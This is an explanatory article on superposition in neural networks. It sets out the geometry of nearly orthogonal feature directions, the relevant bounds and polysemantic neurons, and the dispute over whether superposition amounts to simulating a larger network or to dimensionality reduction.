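# Superposition in neural networks: simulation of a larger network or dimensionality reduction?

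## What superposition is and where the disagreement began

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more properties of an input than it has dimensions. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, where researchers use it to explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers largely agree about the geometry but disagree about what to call it. Some hold that a small network with features in superposition is simulating a larger network. Others hold that it is performing dimensionality reduction, a routine operation in statistics and machine learning that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one.

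### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The most important one here is the ReLU, which returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If a layer has m neurons, it produces m numbers for each network input, such as a photograph or sentence. These numbers form the layer's activation vector, a point in an m-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron.

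A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) started the dispute with *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit to any. The one they had in mind while writing was, roughly, a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. This definition already referred to a larger network before anyone claimed that a small network simulates one.

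The tidiest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, and some neurons do come close. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular orientation. More generally, though, a feature can correspond to a direction: a fixed vector in activation space, possibly involving many neurons, which the network adds in, scaled by the feature's value, when the feature is present. With n features whose values are f₁, …, fₙ and whose directions are w₁, …, wₙ, the activation vector is

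h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The hypothesis that trained networks work approximately like this is called the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, cite evidence for it from language models, where concepts such as the language of a text or a specific landmark often have a direction. Only the step from features to activations needs to be linear. For example, whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters, which the earlier layers have to compute.

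Reading the features back out of h requires a decoder, a procedure that estimates each feature's value from an activation vector. Researchers may use a decoder as a tool for analysis or as a model of what the next layer does. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sort decoders by power. A linear decoder takes weighted sums of the activations, and a slightly stronger one passes those sums through a ReLU. Even stronger decoders solve an optimization problem, searching for a combination of a few features that would account for h.

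### Interference and sparsity

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. If n is larger than m, some directions must overlap, and a reading taken along one of them picks up a share of the others. Take directions of length one and read feature i by the inner product of h with wᵢ. The result is

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ, with the sum running over all other features j.

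The sum is the interference, which is zero if the directions are orthogonal or if no other feature with an overlapping direction is active.

Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. If the first feature is active with value 1 and the others are off, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error when only one is active. If all three features are active with value 1, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

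Much therefore depends on how often features are active together. Features are sparse if only a few of them, k out of n, are active on any one input. This is plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people who are only modestly famous, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that such models process). The overlaps can also be much smaller than ½ in a space of many dimensions. Two directions are nearly orthogonal if the absolute value of their cosine is below a small tolerance ε, and the number of directions that are all nearly orthogonal to one another can grow exponentially with m.

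### Two conditions

Prieto and colleagues turned this picture into a definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

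R² measures how well the decoder recovers each feature. For feature i, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error of the decoder's estimate to the variance of fᵢ. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If the tolerance is δ, every feature in the set must score at least 1 − δ. Because the error is averaged over inputs, a decoder can fail completely on rare inputs and still meet this threshold.

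The recoverability condition excludes sets of overlapping directions from which nobody could extract anything, and the interference condition excludes orthogonal arrangements, even those that look muddled.

Shi and colleagues test the definition on two features stored in a single dimension. Each feature is independently on (value 1) with probability p and otherwise off (value 0), and the layer holds just one number, h = f₁ − f₂. The directions are +1 and −1, so they certainly overlap. To decode, take ReLU(h) as the estimate of the first feature and ReLU(−h) as the estimate of the second. This is correct when neither feature is on and when exactly one is. It fails when both are on, because h is then zero and the decoder reports that both are off. That happens with probability p², which is therefore the mean squared error for each feature. The variance is p(1 − p), so

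R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.01 the score is about 0.99, while the best linear decoder scores ½ no matter how rare the features are. Whether the same stored number satisfies the definition therefore depends on how sparse the features are, how much error is acceptable and which decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues remark that seemingly contradictory results in this literature often differ only in assumptions like these.

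The two conditions do not require more features than dimensions, since two directions that are not quite orthogonal in a very large space would meet them. Elhage and colleagues, however, define superposition as having more features than dimensions. The dispute concerns cases where n is greater than m, the directions overlap, and the values are recoverable.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

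The idea of superposition first came from evidence about neurons. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was responding to something subtle that cats and cars share, and found that it wasn't. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons have to be polysemantic. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than neurons, as a rotation shows. If two neurons each represent one feature, the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). With feature values f₁ and f₂, the first neuron's activation is now about 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second's is about 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so both neurons respond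 to both features and are polysemantic. Yet the inner product of the two directions is still zero, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers both values perfectly. By the first condition this is not superposition. Shi and colleagues use the example to argue for a definition in terms of feature directions, because a rotation changes what each neuron responds to but preserves the inner products.

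Whether a network's features tend to align with its neurons depends on the layer. A word embedding is a vector that stands for a word. Elhage and colleagues note that one could apply any invertible linear map to all the embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model, so no axis in the embedding space is special. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This can encourage features to align with neurons, though often they don't. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a case where a layer has exactly as many features as neurons, but the neurons are still polysemantic because the features point in other directions. They also mention the hypothesis that noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, encourages redundant representations and so produces polysemantic neurons.

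Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Training starts from random weights, so by chance some neuron will begin with a slight connection to two features, which training can then strengthen. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that this can happen even when the layer has plenty of neurons for all the features in the data. They present it as a cause that can operate alongside superposition. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence for superposition, and weaker still for a hidden larger network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post written to distinguish the two, criticizes the confused research proposals that have come from conflating them.

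### From word senses to a bigger AI

The word "superposition" was first used in this field to describe word embeddings, with no reference to a larger network. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied the embeddings of words with several meanings, such as "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that such a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. To test this, they took random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and compared the invented word's vector with the predicted sum. With the embedding method GloVe, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000.

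One can't recover the components of the vector for "tie" from that vector alone, since any vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed the vectors for all the words together. They looked for about 2,000 shared directions, which they named "discourse atoms", such that every word's vector is close to a combination of a few of them. This technique, called sparse coding, was already used in neuroscience and image processing. Elhage and colleagues call Arora and colleagues' paper the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

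Olah and colleagues came to the same term by studying individual neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a pure car neuron, which detected windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that seemed mostly to detect dogs. They named this mixing superposition. They supposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. They also hoped that someone might "unfold" such a network, turning every polysemantic neuron into several pure ones, which is close to the idea that the small network simulates a larger one.

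Elhage and colleagues stated that idea explicitly in 2022. They trained very small networks on artificial sparse data and showed that these networks store more features than they have dimensions, and in limited cases also compute with the stored features. From this they hypothesized that networks in practice are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The paper describes superposition in terms that both sides of the later dispute use. Its main experiment tests whether a network can project a high-dimensional vector into a lower-dimensional one and then recover it, which sounds like dimensionality reduction. But the paper also introduces the high-dimensional vector as the activations of an idealized larger model.

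Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* brought the idea of a simulated larger network to a general audience. Its subtitle describes a bigger AI inside every AI, "trying to get out". The essay explains a newer Anthropic result, in which researchers re-expressed the activity of a 512-neuron language model in terms of as many as 100,000 features. It uses the example of two neurons that represent five concepts as the corners of a pentagon, and describes them as a two-neuron AI simulating a five-neuron AI. Elhage and colleagues had written of a larger network, but Alexander wrote of "a more powerful AI" and added that in some sense the abstract five-neuron AI does all the cognition.

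Several readers objected to this in the comments. One called the talk of simulation overdramatic, arguing that a network that packs a vector of 10,000 numbers into 500 dimensions is doing ordinary dimensionality reduction, much as a flat map leaves out elevation. Another asked why it should be called simulation rather than classification. Someone else replied that describing it as ordinary dimensionality reduction made the effect sound too mundane, given how many nearly orthogonal directions a large space contains. Alexander took the criticism well, and in *Open Thread 305* he listed dyoshida's comment on simulation among the good ones.

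The two conditions for superposition concern only directions and a decoder, not what the network computes with its features, so they do not settle whether superposition is simulation of a larger network or dimensionality reduction.

In the simulation description, each feature in a layer corresponds to a neuron in a hypothetical larger network that has one neuron per feature and no interference. The smaller network performs a noisy version of the larger one's computation.

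In the dimensionality-reduction description, a layer maps a long vector of feature values to a shorter vector that keeps the information later layers need. The shorter vector can carry more features than it has dimensions because the features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear. This description involves only the trained network, not a larger one that it simulates.

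## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

Both descriptions of superposition rely on the geometric fact that a space of m dimensions can fit far more than m directions if the directions may overlap slightly. Exponentially many fit, but the number depends so strongly on m and on the permitted overlap that the standard argument can guarantee fewer than m.

If every direction has length one, the inner product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The question is how many directions fit if every pair must have a cosine between −ε and ε. For example, ε = 0.1 corresponds to angles between about 84 and 96 degrees (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*).

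### Two random directions

When two directions in m dimensions are picked at random, with all directions equally likely, the cosine of the angle between them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of exactly 1/√m. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle, so we can assume the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. The squares of all m coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/m. Because the mean is zero, the standard deviation is the square root of that average.

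In a plane this is 0.71, and two random directions can easily be close together. In 1,000 dimensions it is 0.032. In 12,288 dimensions, the width of the activation vectors in OpenAI's language model GPT-3, it is 0.009. Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, reaches the same figure by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution. The inner product is then a sum of m small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, much as the steps of a random walk do. (Luisto gives 1/√m as the expected value of the cosine, but it is the cosine's typical size. The expected value is zero.)

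Large cosines are not only uncommon but extremely uncommon. The probability that a random pair has a cosine outside the range from −ε to ε is at most

2 exp(−mε²/2).

For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, which is more than six standard deviations, this comes to about four in a billion.

### From one pair to a whole set

A set of n directions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and all of them have to behave. The union bound handles this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability that some pair falls outside the range is therefore at most

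n(n − 1) exp(−mε²/2).

This is below 1 whenever n is at most exp(mε²/4). A random draw then has some chance of producing a set without a bad pair, so such a set must exist. Therefore at least exp(mε²/4) directions fit, rounded down to a whole number. Edmonds gets the same count.

At exactly this size, the argument shows little more than that such a set of directions exists. With a tenth as many directions, a random draw succeeds at least 99% of the time. A lower estimate of the success probability in *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) is consistent with this, at about 37% for the full number and 99% for a tenth of it.

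| Dimensions (m) | Tolerance (ε) | Exponent (mε²/4) | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 12,288 | 0.1 | 30.72 | about 2 × 10¹³ |

The first row guarantees only 12 directions, far fewer than the 1,000 exactly orthogonal axes the space already has. Doubling the tolerance quadruples the exponent and raises the guarantee to 22,000. At the width of GPT-3, even the stricter tolerance guarantees about 20 trillion directions.

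The 12 is low mainly because random choice itself stops working after a few dozen directions, though the union bound is also somewhat loose. In 1,000 dimensions, about one random pair in 650 has a cosine outside ±0.1. A set of 36 random directions has 630 pairs, so it will contain about one such pair on average.

Choosing the directions one at a time guarantees more of them. Each direction rules out only the part of the sphere too closely aligned with it or its opposite, which is at most a fraction 2 exp(−mε²/2) of the sphere. Another direction fits until these parts cover the sphere, so the method gives at least ½ exp(mε²/2) directions, roughly half the square of the earlier count. *Sets of unit vectors with small subset sums* (2012) states a guarantee of nearly the same size, (1 + ε²/2)ᵐ, for sufficiently large m. For 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, however, choosing one at a time guarantees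 only 74 directions.

### How much room there really is

Algebra does much better than chance in this case. *Sets of unit vectors with small subset sums* also contains an explicit construction based on polynomials over a finite field, a number system with only q elements in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. It works as follows:

1. Take every polynomial of degree at most s, and draw its graph on a grid of q by q cells, marking one cell in each column.
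2. Turn each grid into a vector with a 1 for every marked cell and a 0 for every other cell.
3. Subtract 1/q from every entry, and scale the vector to length one.

Two different polynomials of degree at most s agree at no more than s inputs, so their graphs share at most s marked cells. If they agree at a inputs, the cosine between their vectors is (a − 1)/(q − 1). The vectors lie in a space of q² − q dimensions rather than q², because each column of the grid now sums to zero.

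With q = 32 and s = 4 there are 32⁵ polynomials, or about 33.5 million. Their vectors fit in 992 dimensions, and every cosine lies between −0.032 and 0.097. So a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at least 33 million directions at a tolerance of 0.1. The union bound guarantees only 12 because it is limited to what one can prove by choosing directions at random.

Luisto used simulation to look for sets of nearly orthogonal directions in dimensions typical of smaller language models. He tried random directions, random projections of the axes of a larger space, and a method that starts with random directions and moves them apart as if they repelled one another. For the first two methods, he also tried generating twice as many directions as needed and discarding half. In his best set of 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.082. From results like this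 he suggested that the achievable numbers in 768 dimensions lie between about 10³ and 10⁵. The upper figure is too low for a tolerance of 0.1, because the polynomial construction with q = 27 and s = 3 gives 531,441 directions in only 702 dimensions, with no cosine above 0.077.

Nobody knows the true maximum in such spaces. Luisto relates the question to sphere packing, the problem of fitting as many equal balls as possible into a space, which is unsolved in most dimensions. Surrounding each direction with a cap on the sphere and dividing the area of the sphere by the area of one cap gives an upper limit, but a very loose one. For 768 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 10¹³⁴. For exactly orthogonal directions, the same method gives a limit of about 10¹¹⁷, although the true maximum is 768.

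### What "exponentially many" promises

When the tolerance ε stays fixed, the number of nearly orthogonal directions guaranteed by the union bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the growth factor per dimension can be very close to 1. At ε = 0.1, the guaranteed number doubles with every 277 extra dimensions and exceeds the number of axes only above about 3,200 dimensions. At ε = 0.2, it doubles every 69 dimensions and exceeds the number of axes above about 650.

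If the tolerance has to shrink as the space grows, the exponential growth can vanish. For example, if cosines must stay within three standard deviations of zero, then ε = 3/√m. The exponent is then 9/4, and the guarantee is nine directions, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or a million. A claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features is therefore incomplete without specifying how much overlap its decoder can tolerate.

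The count also describes how many directions can fit in a space, and a trained network may arrange its vectors differently. Luisto measured the cosines between input embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens before the model takes context into account, in several language models. Random directions in 768 dimensions would have a mean cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036. The mean was 0.27 in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.44 in one version of Google's BERT, so these embeddings are far from nearly orthogonal.

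This does not refute the picture of nearly orthogonal features, for two reasons. First, a token's embedding may be a sum of several feature directions, as word vectors are in Arora and colleagues' account. Two sums that share a component will have a positive cosine.

The other is that feature directions can overlap heavily without interfering. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction along which a network stores a feature from the direction along which a decoder reads it. Each reading direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the storage directions of the other features. They prove that the storage directions can be highly correlated with one another, and so can the reading directions. For example, we can take a set of nearly orthogonal directions and add the same extra vector to each, at right angles to all of them. This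 uses one more dimension and gives every pair of storage directions a clearly positive cosine. A decoder that reads along the original directions still gets the same values, because the extra vector contributes nothing to them.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Discussions of superposition often justify the exponential count with a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. The lemma concerns distances. Take any N points in a space of any dimension, and any distortion η between 0 and 1. If

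m > 8 ln(N)/η²,

then there is a linear map L into m dimensions that changes the squared distance between every two of the points by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η. (Proofs differ in the constant, and 8 is a common choice.) The standard proof projects the points at random and shows that the projection has some chance of working for all pairs at once, which is again a union bound.

The condition depends on the logarithm of the number of points, but not on the original dimension. Luisto gives the example of 10,000 images of a million pixels each. About 7,000 dimensions are enough to preserve all the distances between them with a distortion of 0.1. For 10 million images, about 13,000 are enough.

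To get nearly orthogonal directions, apply the lemma to the n axes of an n-dimensional space together with the origin. Each axis vector v has length one, and any two are a squared distance of 2 apart. Including the origin means that the map also nearly preserves lengths. For two axis vectors v and w,

⟨Lv, Lw⟩ = ½(‖Lv‖² + ‖Lw‖² − ‖Lv − Lw‖²).

The first two terms in the parentheses are each within η of 1 and the last is within 2η of 2, so the inner product lies between −2η and 2η. Lv and Lw each have length at least √(1 − η), so the cosine of the angle between them is at most 2η/(1 − η) in absolute value. L therefore maps the n axes to n nearly orthogonal directions in m dimensions, and n can grow exponentially with m.

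The lemma gives a weak lower bound on the number of directions, though. A tolerance of ε requires a distortion of ε/(2 + ε), slightly less than half as large, and the exponent depends on the square of the distortion. At ε = 0.1 and the width of GPT-3, the lemma guarantees 31 directions, while the direct union bound guarantees 20 trillion. At that tolerance, the lemma guarantees more directions than there are axes only above about 37,000 dimensions. Luisto applied it to 768 dimensions with a tolerance of one third and got 13 directions, but he had rounded the distortion up to one sixth. The exact value of one seventh gives only 6. The bound is weak partly because the lemma preserves the distances within an arbitrary set of points, which is much more than is needed here.

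Luisto introduces the lemma as a tool for dimensionality reduction, and the map does reduce the number of dimensions. But the space it starts from has one axis for every feature, like a layer of the larger network that the simulation description assumes. The same linear map fits both descriptions, so the existence of many nearly orthogonal directions is not evidence for one over the other.

### The least possible overlap

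There are also limits in the other direction. When n directions share m dimensions and n is greater than m, the squares of their cosines cannot all be small. Summed over all ordered pairs of different directions (so that each pair counts twice), they satisfy

Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

Shi and colleagues give a short proof. The inner products form an n-by-n table, the Gram matrix. Each direction has length one, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and the eigenvalues add up to n. The directions lie in an m-dimensional space, so at most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal n/m, so it is at least n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/m − n, which equals n(n − m)/m.

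Five directions in a plane meet the bound exactly when they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The bound is 5 × (5 − 2)/2 = 7.5. Each direction has two neighbors at 72 degrees, with a cosine of 0.309, and two others at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.809. The squared cosines are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, and all five contribute 7.5.

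Overlap can be concentrated in a few pairs of directions even when its total is minimal. For four directions in a plane, the minimum total is 4. Two opposite pairs at right angles reach this minimum, with all of the overlap inside the pairs, where the cosine is −1. Four directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees also reach it, but their largest cosine is 0.71 in absolute value.

The bound on the total implies one on the worst pair. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared cosine is at least the average one. Hence some pair has a cosine, ignoring sign, of at least

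√((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. For n much larger than m, it approaches 1/√m, the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions. Random directions therefore have close to the minimum total overlap when there are many of them. With ten times as many features as dimensions, their expected total is only about 11% above the minimum. A careful arrangement can still reduce the largest overlap between any two directions.

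A set meets the Welch bound only if all its cosines have the same absolute value and the total overlap is minimal. Mathematicians call such a set an equiangular tight frame. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are one example. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a larger one with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every cosine is 1/7 or −1/7. The pentagon does not meet the bound, which is 0.61 for five directions in a plane, because its largest cosine is 0.81 in absolute value. No other five directions in a plane have a lower maximum, because five lines through a point in a plane always include two that are at most 36 degrees apart, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81.

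Solving the Welch bound for n shows how many directions fit when the tolerance is very strict. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, derive this and a second limit from a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon about the rank of matrices that are close to the identity:

- If ε is below 1/√m, then n is at most m(1 − ε²)/(1 − mε²). In 1,000 dimensions with ε = 0.01, at most 1,111 directions fit, which is 11% more than the axes alone.
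- If ε is between 1/√m and ½, then n is at most 2 to the power c·m·ε²·log(1/ε), where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The second limit and the union-bound count both have mε² in the exponent, so their exponents differ only by constants and a factor of log(1/ε). Together they place the change at a tolerance of about 1/√m. Well below that, only a few directions beyond the first m fit. Exponential growth requires a tolerance above 1/√m, but not far above it. The 33 million polynomial directions, for example, need about 3/√m.

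### Why a sum can still be unreadable

All these results concern pairs of directions, but a decoder receives the sum of all the active features. If k features are active with value 1 and every cosine is at most ε in absolute value, the interference in one reading can be as large as kε. With ε = 0.1 and ten active features, it can reach 1, so an absent feature can give the same reading as a present one. Edmonds points out that the terms usually have mixed signs and largely cancel, leaving an error of about ε√k, or 0.3 in this example. Garg and colleagues rule out the worst case by requiring cosines k times smaller. Because the exponent in the number of directions that fit depends on the square of the tolerance, this requirement reduces the exponent by a factor of about k².

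This interference causes errors when a feature is read along a single direction, but a more complex decoder might remove them. In other cases, no decoder can recover the features because two different sets of them produce the same vector. For example, three equally active features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane sum to zero, which is also the vector produced when no feature is active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that this ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three features are active at a time and their values are never negative.

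However, sparsity and near-orthogonality are not always enough to identify the active features. In four dimensions, for example, the directions ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1) add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), which is also the sum of the first two axes. These directions have cosines as large as ½ with the axes, but the same problem can occur in wide spaces with small cosines. In 1,024 dimensions, the 1,024 axes can be combined with a second set of 1,024 orthogonal directions whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32. No two of these 2,048 directions have a cosine above 0.032 in absolute value, and the Welch bound shows that no set of this size could keep every cosine below 0.022. Even so, some 32 of the axes have the same sum as some 32 directions from the second set. If the features for those 32 axes are each active with value 1, the activation vector is the same as when the other 32 features are, so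 no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

A random choice of 32 features would almost never produce such a coincidence. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on whether a decoder must work on every sparse input or only on typical ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds that about k log n dimensions are enough to read a typical input linearly, whereas a guarantee for every input needs a number that grows roughly as k².

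## The case for simulation of a larger network

The case for simulation concerns what a network does with its features as well as how it stores them. Elhage and colleagues did not lay it out as a formal argument, but their paper contains these steps:

1. A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron.
2. A small network represents the same features along overlapping directions. It therefore holds the values of the larger network's neurons, plus some interference.
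3. The small network also computes with these features while they are in superposition.
4. The small network therefore does approximately what the larger network would do.

The third step matters most because there would be little reason to say that a network simulated a larger one if it only stored the larger network's values. A compressed copy of a program similarly contains the whole program but doesn't run it. Elhage and colleagues based this step on an experiment in which small networks learned to compute the absolute values of more features than they had neurons.

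Other researchers took up the idea. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, described a larger, sparser network that gets "projected down and folded on top of itself" to make the network we observe. Bereska and Gavves describe observed networks as "compressed simulations" of larger ones, which combines the vocabulary of both sides. (Their review also contains a "simulation hypothesis", but that is the unrelated idea that a model trained to predict text will simulate the processes that produced the text.)

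### Features as neurons of a larger network

Elhage and colleagues define features as the neurons of a sufficiently large network. Curve detectors qualify, for example, because they appear in vision models of many sizes. This definition avoids the problems they had found with two others. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out anything a network has learned that people haven't, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold.

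Elhage and colleagues listed several problems with the definition. They called it slightly circular and noted that it doesn't help with features that researchers have only hypothesized or observed in superposition, which are the features the simulation argument is about.

In a footnote to their paper, they expected that any given feature would get its own neuron in a large enough network, as long as features are not all equally important. But they also expected that arbitrarily large networks could still have a large fraction of their features in superposition. Each feature might therefore get its own neuron at some size, even if no single size is enough for all of them. This is a problem for the argument, which needs a single larger network that represents every feature without interference. That network may have to be an idealization rather than something one could get by training with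 more neurons.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the Anthropic paper that Scott Alexander's essay explained, also uses the idea of "noisy simulation". But Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that removing superposition does not produce one neuron per feature. When they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

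Their explanation uses a network with one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors this polysemantic neuron.

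This example depends on a shortage of neurons, so it doesn't directly refute a definition about networks that have plenty. But adding neurons doesn't always lower the loss. Two on-off neurons have four joint states, one for each feature, and that is enough to predict every token correctly. Each neuron is then on for two of the features, and training would not favor four dedicated neurons because they would not lower the loss any further.

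Some features may not suit a single neuron. Bereska and Gavves cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and use it to calculate with days. Representing a position on a circle continuously takes two coordinates. Anthropic researchers later wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online series of interpretability papers, that their 2022 definition of a linear representation had treated two claims as one, including the claim that features are one-dimensional.

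During the 2023 talk, Olah said he had no very compelling definition of a feature. He favored thinking of it as a fundamental unit of a network's computation, but did not know how to make that precise. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features, but in a trained language model the first step of the argument remains an assumption.

### What the noise does

In the pentagon arrangement, the two-neuron network can't distinguish some combinations of features. If the five directions are numbered in order around the circle, directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times direction 2. When features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, a network with five dedicated neurons would have neurons 1 and 3 switched on, but the two-neuron network has the same activation vector as when only feature 2 is active, with value 0.618. Alexander gives the same kind of example in *God Help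 Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, where "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple". He says this noise is why networks don't simulate infinitely powerful ones.

The pentagon is a weak example of simulated thinking, however. Elhage and colleagues trained that network to reproduce its input, so the five-neuron network it supposedly simulates only passes five numbers through unchanged. Their evidence for computation came from the separate experiment with absolute values. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post, *The Story So Far*, described the relation between neurons and concepts as a "many-to-many mapping", which doesn't require a second network.

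### Unfolding a small network into a larger one

If the small network literally simulates a larger one, we should be able to recover the larger network from it. Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to do this when all n feature directions are known. Given an activation vector, we search for a combination of a few features that accounts for it, using methods from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. With high probability this gives the n feature values, which are also the activations of the larger network's n neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this unfolding the activations, and they call the neurons of the unfolded network "virtual neurons".

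A network also has weights. If the step from one layer to the next is linear, the feature directions determine these too. Let V be the matrix of weights between the two layers, and let rᵢ be the direction along which a decoder reads feature i in the second layer. The reading is

⟨rᵢ, Vh⟩ = Σ ⟨rᵢ, Vwⱼ⟩ fⱼ,

with the sum running over all features j in the first layer. The number ⟨rᵢ, Vwⱼ⟩ is then the weight from virtual neuron j to virtual neuron i.

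The simulation description is appealing largely because of virtual weights, the weights between virtual neurons. The weights into InceptionV1's car neuron, for example, show that it detects windows above wheels. If windows, wheels and cars each involved dozens of neurons that also served other features, the individual weights would not show this circuit, but the virtual weights still could.

However, the small network's size limits which virtual weights it can have. If both layers have n features, the virtual weights form an n-by-n matrix. All the information passes through m dimensions, so this matrix has rank at most m, while the weight matrix of a real network with n neurons per layer could have rank n. Suppose the larger network only has to copy each feature to the next layer. Its weight matrix is then the identity, which has rank n. When n is greater than m, the small network can't reproduce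 that matrix exactly, and the wrong entries cause interference. A ReLU can remove some of these errors, but only if they are small enough or have the right sign.

### Saving neurons without saving computation

Elhage and colleagues expected a network with superposition to perform about as well as a significantly larger network with one feature per neuron. They pointed out that networks are constrained by the number of arithmetic operations rather than the number of neurons. In most architectures, a neuron requires the same number of operations whether or not it is active, so the larger network would spend most of its operations on neurons that output zero.

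Mixture-of-experts models avoid part of this computation. They group neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks on each input, so neurons specialized in German don't have to run on French text. Such a model can have many times more neurons for a similar amount of computation if the neurons it needs at the same time tend to be in the same blocks.

Elhage and colleagues took this idea to its limit by imagining a network that uses computation only for active neurons. In such a network, a polysemantic neuron that responds to two features, each present in 1% of inputs and never together, would be active on 2% of inputs. Two dedicated neurons, each active on 1% of inputs, would use the same total computation and keep the features distinct. In an ordinary network, which computes every neuron on every input, replacing the one neuron with two would double the computation.

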